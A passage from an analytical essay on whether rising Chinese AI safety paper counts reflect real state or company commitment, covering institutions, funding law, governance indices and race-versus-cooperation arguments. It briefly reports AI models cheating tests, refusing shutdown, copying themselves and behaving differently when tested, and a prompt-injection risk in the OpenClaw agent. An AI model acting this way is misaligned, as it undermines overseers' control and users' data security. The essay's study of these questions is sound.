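Many of these professors were already well known for work in other subjects. Concordia checked whether the leading safety researchers in the 11 groups it listed in May 2024 had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or appeared in a ranking of the most-cited scientists. Eight of the groups had someone with at least one of these honours. Concordia reasonably treated this as a sign that the safety work would be good, but the ranking counted citations only up to the end of 2022, before most Chinese research on frontier safety existed. The groups include Fudan University's natural language processing group and Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, which joined the list in 2024. Their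 names suggest that they were established laboratories that took up safety as a new topic, although their leaders may have hired new students to work on it.

### What the new institutions add

Shanghai AI Lab contributed to about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. It has a programme on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. But the lab also builds the InternLM models, and IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes its main purpose as supporting China's AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs.

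Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, has argued since 2024 that capability and safety should rise together, along what he calls a 45-degree line. A lab that follows this principle will spend more on safety as its models improve, but not necessarily by giving anything up, since its spending on capability rises too. More safety papers from the lab would then be evidence of growth, but only weak evidence that safety had become a higher priority relative to other goals.

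Zhou also chairs the group that drafts China's national standards on AI safety. According to *AI Safety in China*, the group's vice-chairs come from official bodies, including CAICT and a research institute of the public security ministry. So the group gives existing experts another job, and it has few positions.

Shanghai's local government founded an AI safety and governance lab in July 2024, and Beijing's founded one that September. By early 2025, Concordia had seen no news of activity at the Shanghai lab. The Beijing lab has since released a tool for checking the security of an AI agent, which is useful but adds little to a count of papers.

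Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub in July 2026. Its founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing, and the hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. Speakers at the launch named as models Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which both give safety researchers from different organisations a place to work together. If the hub succeeds, it could create the kind of career path China now lacks, but it opened too recently to have affected the published counts.

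ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up two units with similar names in 2026. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. According to TechNode, this department grew out of a data team from 2023, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning data for ByteDance's models and checking the data's quality. Little of this work is safety research.

The other unit, which ByteDance's research division Seed announced in October, is much closer to what people mean by AI safety. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the Model-Alignment & Preparedness department will set rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, and build tests and safeguards. It will also work on the risk that advanced models help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Seed is reportedly the first frontier lab in China to have a separate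 department for alignment.

Most of the department's initial staff already worked for ByteDance. Seed transferred its Responsible AI team, which Concordia had listed as a key group in 2024, and some of the people who worked on its chat models. It also plans to start by hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed promised the team computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier-model teams. This is the part of the plan that could take resources from model development, since a chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next model at the same time. But in its own statement, quoted in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, ByteDance promises only resources in keeping with frontier research and gives no amount. Even if each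 of the ten new researchers gets as much computing as a colleague who builds models, they will use little of ByteDance's total.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) added even fewer people. When it launched in February 2025, it had no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk. Its founders assembled it from people who already worked at Tsinghua, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues were surprised that one member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, had little connection to AI. They suggest that the centre may provide administrative support, or represent development interests alongside safety ones.

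This structure doesn't prove that the government is indifferent. Canada, France and India also built their AI safety institutes out of existing organisations, and a network spares the Chinese government from choosing one institution over the others. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to matter mainly by giving its experts more influence. Those experts include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

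CnAISDA hosted a plenary session on safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Companies also renewed safety commitments under its name there, although AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was not among them. None of this required many new researchers, and an analyst who added up the researchers at CnAISDA, Tsinghua and CAICT would count many people twice.

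### Who pays for the research?

The Chinese state probably pays for most of the country's safety research, through university salaries, research grants and laboratory budgets. No public total for this spending appears to exist, and EconoTimes noted the lack of funding figures specific to AI safety. Even with full accounts, estimating the total would take much guesswork, because the large state-backed institutions also do a lot of other work. Counting an institution's whole budget would greatly overstate its safety spending, while counting only its safety team's budget would leave out the team's share of buildings, computers and administrators.

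Without spending figures, it is impossible to tell whether state spending on safety has grown faster than on AI in general. Experts' requests suggest that they found the funding too low. By 2024, Chinese experts were discussing minimum levels of funding for safety research. In September of that year, participants at a meeting in Venice led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists called for a global effort to fund such research.

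Charitable donations are easier to count. Nick Corvino writes in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", which he sees as a bigger obstacle than ideology. He estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety and predicts that they will give more than $1 billion in 2027, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public.

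Corvino's figures for charity as a whole explain much of the difference:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations, 2023 | $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Share from companies | 77% | 7% |
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Their combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

If Chinese donors gave the same fraction of their donations to AI safety as American donors do, Chinese AI safety would receive about $9–23 million a year. This assumes that all the Western money in Corvino's estimate came from Americans, which would make the fraction between 0.04% and 0.11%. Most of the gap in safety philanthropy would therefore remain even if donors in the two countries had the same priorities.

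The shortage is worst in personal giving. American companies gave a little over twice as much as Chinese ones, but American individuals gave about 80 times as much as Chinese individuals. Personal giving matters for an unusual cause because one rich person can support it without persuading a board. Cognitive Revolution traces almost the whole Western field of AI safety to small groups that found such a patron and then worked on an unpopular idea for years. Chinese billionaires have about a quarter as much wealth as American ones, so a few of them could easily pay for a similar field if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

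### Charities and foreign money under Chinese law

Two laws from 2016 make this difficult. The Charity Law gave charities a clear legal status and tax benefits, but requires them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The law steers donors towards causes the state already approves of, and in 2023 health and education together received 62% of donations. Scientific research received about 10%, or 14.6 billion yuan, but nobody has published how much of that went to AI safety. A series of scandals at large charities has also left many people unwilling to donate.

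China's Overseas NGO Law restricts money from abroad. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China, supervised by the public security authorities, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. For example, a foundation in California might want to pay three researchers at a small Beijing nonprofit for a year. Without a registered office, it would need an approved partner to file the project, receive the money in the partner's bank account and keep separate records of it. If it found no partner, it could not legally fund the work.

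Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese nonprofits got 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law and 80–90% from Chinese sources a few years later. A foundation that gives nothing to Chinese safety groups may therefore be responding to the law, and a Chinese group with no foreign money may have plenty of willing donors.

### Why philanthropy is a poor comparison

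Comparing donations captures only one source of research funding. In the West, philanthropy pays many safety researchers at independent nonprofits. In China, similar researchers usually work at universities, where the state pays much of the cost. If a Chinese professor and an American nonprofit researcher write the same paper, the American's salary may appear in Corvino's estimate, but the professor's won't appear in any figure for philanthropy. Western governments also fund safety research, and the British government pays for its own institute.

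Research output and philanthropy are only loosely connected. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries write between 50 and a few hundred frontier safety papers a month. By that very rough estimate, Chinese output is somewhere between equal and several times lower. The gap in philanthropic money is far wider. Some of the Western money pays for policy work, training courses and other things that don't produce technical papers.

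A narrower form of Corvino's argument holds despite this objection. He calls some state-backed safety work very impactful, but he worries that state-funded researchers depend on officials and senior colleagues to recognise a problem first. When he became interested in AI safety in 2019, many of its central ideas still sounded like science fiction, and people could pursue them partly because they didn't need political approval. A field without independent money may do well on accepted topics but be slow to find new ones. Counting papers can't reveal that weakness, because a paper on a familiar topic counts as much as one that opens a new line of research.

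China has private funding for AI safety, but much of it goes to compliance. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who help companies get onto the government's list of approved AI products, which includes more than 6,000 companies. Other firms sell safety testing. This spending leads to few papers.

### New resources or a change of topic?

Safety papers can increase because the field gains people and money, or because existing researchers switch to safety from other subjects. Comparing growth in papers with growth in groups should help distinguish these explanations. During 2024, the number of groups more than doubled while monthly papers stayed level. From the end of 2024 to mid-2026, monthly papers roughly tripled while the list of groups grew by only a sixth.

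This would mean that new groups entered the field in 2024 and then each published much more, but only if Concordia used the same rule throughout, which it probably didn't. Output per group is also ambiguous. A laboratory can publish more about safety because it has hired people, because its members have dropped other projects, or because experiments on chatbots have become cheaper.

Comparing each group's safety papers with its other papers would be more informative. If a laboratory published 12 papers in both 2023 and 2025, and the number on safety rose from one to six, it shifted work towards safety. If it instead published 17 papers in 2025, six of them on safety, its other output held steady and it probably grew. An analyst could also check how many authors were publishing for the first time and how many had published on other topics for years.

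The timing suggests that at least the early growth came from existing researchers changing subject. Chinese output first rose sharply around the end of 2023, months before Shanghai and Beijing founded their safety labs. A professor can give a student a new project within weeks, but a new institute needs approval, premises and staff before it produces anything. The later rise, which ZDNet Korea reported for the year to June 2025, came after the two cities had founded their labs, but neither lab is known to have written many of the papers. Tsinghua's hub and Seed's department opened after Concordia had counted 57 papers in a single month. Universities and companies may have set up these institutions because they noticed that their researchers had already entered the field. New grants or posts inside universities could have started earlier, since they attract much less attention than the opening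 of an institute.

Changing subject can still involve a sacrifice. A professor has a limited number of students, and each one who works on deceptive AI is one fewer working on computer vision. If she accepts fewer citations or more difficulty finding funding as a result, she has shown her own commitment. But safety papers tend to attract more citations than other AI papers, so she may have given up very little. Her choice is also almost no evidence of the government's commitment, since it may have paid her the same salary either way.

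The funding acknowledgements in papers could reveal more about the government's role. Researchers usually name their funders and often give a grant number, which readers can use to find the grant's title and start date. Suppose a group in Nanjing published a paper in 2025 on bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. If the group acknowledged a 2021 grant for machine translation, it had probably used existing money for a new purpose. If it acknowledged a 2024 grant for large-model safety, a funder had set money aside for safety before the paper appeared.

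Researchers could calculate what share of all the papers in Concordia's database acknowledged a grant specifically for safety each year. If that share rose along with the number of papers, it would be good evidence that funders had changed their priorities. If the number of papers tripled and the share stayed near zero, the growth would have come mainly from general research money.

Acknowledgements also have weaknesses. They rarely give amounts, and 30 papers may acknowledge the same grant, so counting acknowledgements would overstate the number of grants. Authors sometimes list a grant that contributed little because they need to show its funder some results. A researcher at Shanghai AI Lab whose work is funded entirely from the lab's own budget may have no grant to acknowledge. And when a ministry invites proposals on *anquan*, a group that has always studied image classifiers may describe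 its next project as safety research. The grant would then be evidence of what the ministry wanted, but not of what the researchers cared about.

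## How well does a count track what governments do?

A government that takes AI risk seriously can fund an institute to test models, impose duties on developers or accept slower progress, each of which requires some sacrifice. If publication counts reveal a country's commitment, countries with more safety papers should tend to do more of these things. The table compares four countries, using ETO's figures for papers.

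| | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Public safety institute and money | Binding duties on developers | Stated policy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | Institute since 2023; up to $10 million in 2024 | No comprehensive federal law; some state laws | President rejects guardrails and prefers a voluntary accord |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | Network of existing bodies; no budget of its own at launch | Registration and testing of public AI services; incident reports to the authorities | Equal emphasis on development and safety; non-binding framework revised in September |
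| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | Large institute since 2023; £100 million to start | No law specific to frontier AI | No frontier AI bill in the government's September update |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | Institute built from existing organisations; about $2.5 million for "safe and trusted AI" | No general AI law | Reliance on existing laws |

The sums are early budgets and cover different things. Britain's £100 million went to the taskforce that became its institute. India's figure is the safety part of its national AI programme, about 0.2% of the total. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* points out that several members of China's network, CnAISDA, were already doing the research, testing and standards work that other countries assign to an institute.

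The United States has by far the most papers, but its federal government imposes few duties on developers. In September 2026 President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). Later that month he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". His administration had already repealed a Biden-era executive order on safe AI. A six-year total of papers can't show such a reversal, because most of the papers predate it.

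Britain has about a fifth as many AI safety papers as the United States but gave its AI safety institute far more initial funding than the United States gave its own. The British institute can't compel developers to do anything and depends on their cooperation to test models before release. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, the government had published an update that listed no bill on frontier AI.

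India and Britain have published almost the same number of AI safety papers in total. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, India's rose from about 65 papers a year in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, while Britain's rose from about 270 to 590. That would put India well ahead by 2024, although its government has spent much less on safety. Indian papers average 13 citations each, compared with 37.8 for British ones.

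### China's framework and its standards group

A cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the latest version (3.0) of China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the national internet regulator.

Version 3.0 focuses more on systems that act on their own. According to a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, this version treats AI agents and robots as separate categories of risk and analyses cases in which models cheated in tests or refused to shut down. It recommends giving each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for dangerous operations, and withdrawing the agent's credentials when its work ends. It also adds a five-level risk scale.

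These precautions against losing control of an agent are sensible, but the framework covers much more. The same commentary lists threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity among the risks. The framework even treats supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. A yearly revision is therefore evidence that officials pay attention to AI *anquan* in general, but not that any one of these risks has become a priority.

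The framework can still lead to binding duties. According to OhmyNews, it leads to national standards, then to industry-specific rules, and finally to company practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. China has also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, as AI Safety in China reported.

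In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. A group that also dealt with quantum computing had previously handled the subject. AI Safety in China took the change as a sign that safety was rising in the committee's priorities. At the first meeting Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. A few days later TC260 published priorities that included the safety of agents, safeguards for AI systems, services that imitate people, and the protection of personal data. TC260 did not single out weapons misuse or loss of control, though work on agents and safeguards could help with both.

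The day after the release of version 3.0, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and security. He also called for prompt action to keep AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). The statement was easy to make and had an obvious diplomatic use, since China's president was expected in Washington later that month. It is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than a single enforced rule would be.

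### What four countries can and can't show

A publication count is not a reliable guide to what a government does. Britain and India have nearly equal totals but very different institutes, and the United States leads in papers while its national government prefers voluntary promises. Papers and government action might still go together in most countries, with these as exceptions.

Four countries are too few to measure a correlation. Even if their rankings by papers and by government action matched perfectly, the result would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Four countries can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A perfect reversal would be just as likely and just as striking, so the chance of a result this extreme is over 8%.

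The result would also depend on what counted as government action. Across these four countries, the rank correlation between total papers and initial institute funding is exactly 0 if China's network is ranked last because it has no budget. Using growth in papers instead of the total lowers the correlation to −0.6. Ranking countries by binding duties instead of funding gives a correlation with total papers of about 0.7, if China is ranked first, the United States second for its state laws, and Britain and India tied for last. Someone could choose whichever of these results supported the conclusion they preferred.

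The four countries aren't a random sample either. They differ in size, wealth and the importance of their AI companies, all of which may affect research and regulation. Britain has few companies that train leading models, for example, so strict rules would cost its economy less than America's. A useful study would need several dozen countries, the same measure of action for each, and a way to adjust for wealth and the size of the AI industry.

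### How national indices treat papers

Several Chinese institutes publish indices that score many countries on AI governance. Zeng Yi, who signed the call to pause giant AI experiments, leads the team behind the best-documented one. Chinese government research programmes partly funded that index.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, scored 40 countries on 43 indicators. They averaged the indicators into 17 dimensions, the dimensions into four pillars, and the pillars into a total out of 100. AI safety papers are one of three indicators in the governance research dimension, and that dimension is one of five in its pillar. The papers therefore make up 1/3 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/60 of the total, or about 1.7%. The indicator combines the number of safety papers with their share of all AI papers, so the number alone counts for about 0.8%.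 These weights are approximate because the team rescaled the scores of some dimensions.

AI papers of every kind are one of four indicators in one of three dimensions of the pillar for AI development. That gives them 1/48 of the total, or 2.1%, which is slightly more than safety papers get. A country could therefore gain slightly more by improving its score for AI research in general than by improving its safety research score by the same amount.

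Papers had little to do with China's rise to first place in the AGILE Index in 2025. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gave the United States 72.3 points, China 68.5, Britain 61.4 and India 48.1. The next edition attributed America's fall to second place mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of the Biden order. But the indicator for a comprehensive AI law makes up only about 1.2% of the score, so dropping from full marks to zero on it would not have erased America's 3.8-point lead. The methods section of that edition also still gives the United States as an example of a country with full marks on the indicator. The index grew from 14 countries to 40, which probably affected the ranking too, because the team scores countries relative to one another.

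New keywords can change the research figures just as much. The first edition put the share of AI papers dealing with governance at 3–4%. The second, using a revised keyword list, put it at 14% for 2024 and above 10% for 2020. Most of the difference between the editions must therefore come from the new method rather than a sudden rise in interest.

A related index gives safety papers a larger role. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which Zeng introduces, has 12 dimensions, including one for safety papers, grouped into six pillars. Its description of methods doesn't give a weight for papers. If it averages dimensions and pillars equally, as the AGILE Index does, papers count for 1/12 of the total, or about 8%. In this index, papers are evidence of a country's research attention and capability, which is a more modest claim than saying they show commitment.

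The index also has its own count of papers, taken from the computer science database DBLP. Its team chose keywords with help from DeepSeek's R1 model and a major international report on AI safety.

| | ETO papers, 2019–2024 | Papers in the *Global Index* | *Global Index* score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 9,319 | 76.0 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 1,772 | 74.6 |
| China | 6,772 | 9,521 | 72.7 |
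| India | 2,327 | 784 | 27.5 |

China narrowly leads the United States in this count, while ETO puts the United States far ahead. India has 94% as many papers as Britain in ETO's data but only 44% as many in this count. The choice of topics may explain part of the difference for China, because data privacy and security is one of the largest subjects in this count, and ETO excludes most research on privacy. Whether China or the United States leads therefore depends on which count is compared with policy.

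Six countries in the index have between 600 and 810 safety papers each: Italy, India, Singapore, France, South Korea and Japan. Their scores range from 27.5 for India to 70.3 for South Korea, which has fewer papers than India. Singapore, France, South Korea and Japan had each set up or chosen a safety institution by early 2025, and all four scored above 54. The index lists no such institution for Italy or India, which both scored below 28. Among these six, scores track institutions more closely than paper counts, partly because the index awards points for having an institution.

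The countries with the most papers also have high scores. All six countries with more than 1,000 papers scored at least 49, while most of the 40 countries scored below 30. This may be because large, rich countries can afford both research and regulators. Zeng and colleagues found that AGILE scores tend to rise with national income per person. The result is also partly due to how the safety index is calculated, since papers are one of its components.

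Even the ranking by government action is uncertain, because other indices define good governance very differently. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Countries score higher for supplying open models and for helping poorer countries with digital infrastructure. The United States scored 77.5 and China 71.4. Britain and India both scored between 45 and 58, though they are 47 points apart in the safety index.

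### Can papers come before policy?

Papers could still be an early sign of government action. Officials may need researchers to identify a danger and develop tests for it before they can write rules. If so, a country's paper count would match its policy a few years later better than its policy in the same year, and comparing the two within a single year would understate how informative the count is.

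Events in China fit this idea. The number of frontier safety papers began to rise sharply at the end of 2023. In September 2025 the second version of the framework included the loss of human control over advanced systems. In February 2026 CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. WG9 followed in March. Its chairman directs the laboratory that contributed to about one in ten of the frontier safety papers in Concordia AI's database.

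This comes closest to a case of papers leading to policy, but the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the other. Officials were also watching foreign governments, new products and the race to build better models. Even if research persuaded them, it may not have been Chinese research, since a committee in Beijing can read an American paper about models that resist shutdown. Officials elsewhere can read foreign research too, so research may shape policy everywhere without making a country's own count a good predictor of what its government does.

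A third factor can prompt both papers and policy. For example, OpenClaw is a risky AI agent that spread quickly through China in early 2026, and its sudden popularity is enough to explain both the government's response and the research on it. The industry ministry issued a warning about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make the agent leak data, and the state security ministry published a guide to using it safely. TC260 also drafted guidance, and researchers at several universities published tools and security frameworks for it.

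Chinese legal scholars may provide a clearer case of published work shaping policy. AI Safety in China reported that two groups drafting proposals for a national AI law gave more attention to extreme risks in 2026. One proposed that developers monitor their models and take measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. If the legislature adopted similar wording, one could trace a binding duty back to published work. But it remains unclear whether China will pass such a law, and ETO might not count the articles behind it if they appeared only in Chinese.

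To test the idea properly, someone would have to record when research on a given danger began to grow quickly in each country and when that country adopted its first binding rule on it. They could then check whether officials cited the research or appointed its authors to drafting committees. The sample would also have to include countries that produced many papers but no rules, because a study limited to countries where rules followed research would always find that the papers came first.

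### How far should a count move an estimate?

To work out a likelihood ratio, suppose the claim is that the Chinese state is committed to AI safety, and the evidence is that the country's safety papers more than quadrupled in five years. The ratio is the probability of that growth if the state is committed, divided by its probability if the state isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

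Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out 40% confident in the state's commitment. Her odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. She thinks the growth in papers had a 90% chance of happening if the state is committed and a 60% chance if it is not. The ratio of those chances is 1.5, and multiplying her odds by it raises them to 1, which is 50% confidence. If she thinks the growth had only a 30% chance without commitment, the ratio is 3, her odds rise to 2, and her confidence rises to 67%.

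Her answer therefore depends mostly on how often the number of papers would grow this much without a government committed to safety. India suggests that this could happen easily. Its output grew almost 16-fold, although the government spent little on safety and passed no general AI law. India is only one case and started from a very low base, but safety's share of AI research also rose in every country that can be compared using ETO's tables, including the United States.

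The ratio has an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. If an uncommitted state had a 60% chance of seeing this growth, the ratio can't be higher than 1/0.6, or 1.67, even if a committed state were certain to see it. A ratio of 3 would require the growth to have had at most a one-in-three chance without the state's commitment, which is hard to maintain given India and the worldwide trend. For the Chinese state, a ratio between 1 and 1.5 is easier to defend, and it would raise a 40% estimate to at most 50%.

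A ratio of 3 is more reasonable for researchers, at least for papers on deception or loss of control. Scientists choose many of their own topics, and those who aren't worried about advanced AI have less reason to choose these. Some still do because the topics are fashionable or likely to be cited, so the ratio isn't enormous. It should be lower for papers on any subject that ETO classes as safety, including ordinary product reliability.

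For the leading companies, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. At least 88% of China's safety papers come from outside the nine developers whose disclosures SemiAnalysis examined, so the total would have grown almost as much if those companies had done nothing. A ratio of 1.1 would raise a 40% estimate only to 42%. A company's own papers would be better evidence, but they would still be weak evidence of whether it used the methods on its products.

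By the same reasoning, China's low safety share may be only weak evidence that its government is indifferent. Japan's share is about as low, yet its government set up a safety institute in February 2024. If a committed government is only slightly less likely than an uncommitted one to have a low share, the likelihood ratio might be 0.8, which would lower the estimated probability that China is committed from 40% to 35%.

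It would also be a mistake to update fully on every new report of the same trend. ETO, Concordia AI and the *Global Index* count many of the same papers, so the second and third reports add much less than the first. Treating the three as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, would raise a probability of 40% to 69%, which is too high. The indices create the same problem because their scores include papers, so someone who has already updated on a count would partly update on it again.

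### Evidence that is harder to fake

Budgets would be more informative than papers if they showed money that a government could have spent on something else. The most useful figure would be yearly spending on independent tests of frontier models, compared with public spending on building them. Records of actual spending are stronger evidence than announcements of large sums, and money budgeted for AI *anquan* could go to content filters instead of these tests.

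A developer that delays a release loses sales, and its country may lose part of its lead. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model. A company that keeps a finished model from some customers while it fixes a dangerous weakness gives up more than one that publishes a paper about the weakness. But a company could also stage a release because it is short of computing power, so whether the delay shows a commitment to safety depends on the reason for it. A delay ordered by a regulator would also be evidence about the state's commitment.

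Even rare enforcement of legal duties can greatly change an estimate of a government's commitment to AI safety. Suppose the Chinese government blocked a leading company's model because it had failed a test for biological weapons misuse. One might give this a 30% chance over a few years if the state were committed to AI safety and a 3% chance if it were not. That tenfold ratio would raise a 40% estimate of commitment to 87%. If the model had failed because it discussed a forbidden political subject, blocking it would be evidence of political control and would hardly change the estimate. Records of refused registrations, fines and withdrawn services, with the reasons for each, would help distinguish these cases.

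Disclosing an incident embarrasses the company and invites regulation. A lack of disclosures is harder to interpret in China than in the United States because, as Colville argues, Chinese companies need the government's permission to disclose. A Chinese developer that says nothing publicly may have had no accident, hidden one, or reported one to the authorities as the law requires. If China published even a yearly summary of serious AI incidents, with the number of cases and what officials did about them, outsiders could begin to tell whether the government acts on the reports it receives or only collects them.

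## How are the counts used to argue for racing or for cooperating?

Much of the American debate over slowing AI development is about what China would do. People who want to race say China would exploit any pause, while people who want to cooperate say China may be worried enough to join one. Publication counts could support either claim, but they appear much more often in arguments for cooperating.

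### The case for racing

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, manages his government's relationship with China on AI. In September 2026 he summed up the argument for racing: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also expected that American military defences would not matter if China pulled ahead. He told a congressional committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

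In these remarks Bessent talked about power and the character of China's government, not about safety research. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was also answering Americans who object to large data centres near their homes.

A version of the argument that did use papers would run as follows:

1. Safety papers make up 1.5% of China's AI research, against 4.5% of America's.
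2. Such a low share shows that China is indifferent to the risks of AI.
3. An indifferent country would not slow down if the United States did, and it would build dangerous systems if it led.
4. By slowing down, the United States would let China take the lead.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of continuing at full speed.

The conclusion is that the United States should not slow down. Papers matter only to the first two premises, and Bessent doesn't need either premise because he can say that China wants to win, whatever it thinks of the risks.

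Other critics of China also rely on evidence other than publication counts. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, draws mainly on what Chinese models can do and how the Communist Party controls the companies that build them. It cites a US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. That figure covers one developer's models at one time, but unlike a count of papers, it describes how the models behave.

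CNAS criticises the "AI race" framing, arguing that comparing the United States with China makes Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. It does not conclude that the United States should simply go faster, and its six recommendations concern testing, warnings and work with allies. One is that the Department of Commerce should publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release.

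The second premise is the weakest. On the figures used earlier, China's low share of safety papers would lower a 40% estimate of its government's commitment only to about 35%. The premise also casts doubt on the United States, because anyone who treats China's 1.5% share as proof of indifference should be uneasy about the American share of 4.5%.

The third premise fails in at least one case. According to Cognitive Revolution, Chinese regulators delayed chatbot launches for roughly six months in 2023 while they wrote standards. They were mainly worried about content, and companies could keep training models in the meantime, so this is not a precedent for a pause in development. But it shows that Beijing will make its AI companies lose time for something it wants more.

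A government can also fear AI for selfish reasons. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue system could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule by causing nationwide chaos. It suggests that Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. A low share of safety papers is not evidence against such fears.

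Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how long the United States slows down and how far ahead it is. The premise may also overstate China's part in the race. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that American companies often blame China for their haste, although the strongest pressure since ChatGPT has come from one another.

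However, showing that China cares about safety would not refute Bessent's argument. China could be seriously worried and still refuse to pause because it expected the United States to carry on. A reply to Bessent has to address that expectation, and more Chinese papers would do little to change it.

### The case for cooperating

In his 2024 article, Sheehan listed research papers first among the evidence that China shared Western concerns about catastrophic risks. But he considered binding agreements "a long shot", since each country would be under great pressure to build the most powerful systems first.

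Sheehan thought narrower exchanges might be possible, as they were in the Cold War, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations. Both sides would first have to recognise a common threat. He cited papers as part of his argument that they were closer to doing so than a year before, though he noted that no comparable safety technology yet existed for AI.

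On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz cited the rise to 50–60 frontier safety papers a month to answer people who say China will never care about AI safety. He also conceded that counting papers is "not that great of a measure", and he got his figure for American output by asking AI models to estimate it.

Labenz put more weight on the papers' topics. He read out the titles of Chinese papers on models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect a test, and compared them with similar Western work. He also quoted a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for safeguards against loss of control to improve faster as AI advances. Labenz asked only that people with an extreme view of China soften it. His evidence is strong enough for that, because a few serious papers can refute the claim that nobody in China cares about AI safety.

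Thorbecke went further, concluding that China no longer needs convincing to take the risks seriously, but that its officials need persuading that AI safety isn't a pretext for holding China back. She cited the rise of roughly 60% in Concordia AI's monthly count and a shift in Chinese regulation from what AI systems can say to what they can do. The growth figure is weak evidence about officials, since it compares only two months and most of the papers come from universities. The change in regulation is better evidence. Thorbecke also reported that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year.

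Other writers on cooperation don't use counts. MIRI relies on statements by Chinese officials and scientists, such as Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 warning about "reckless competition among countries". In AI Frontiers, Elmgren, Singer and Guest judge China by whether its safety association has staff and money and whether its companies keep their promises. They conclude that frontier safety is still a lower priority for China than AI development and economic growth.

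With papers as its main evidence, the argument has three premises:

1. Chinese researchers publish far more papers on frontier AI safety than they did in 2023.
2. The rise shows that China is concerned about severe risks.
3. Countries that share a concern about a danger can agree on measures against it.

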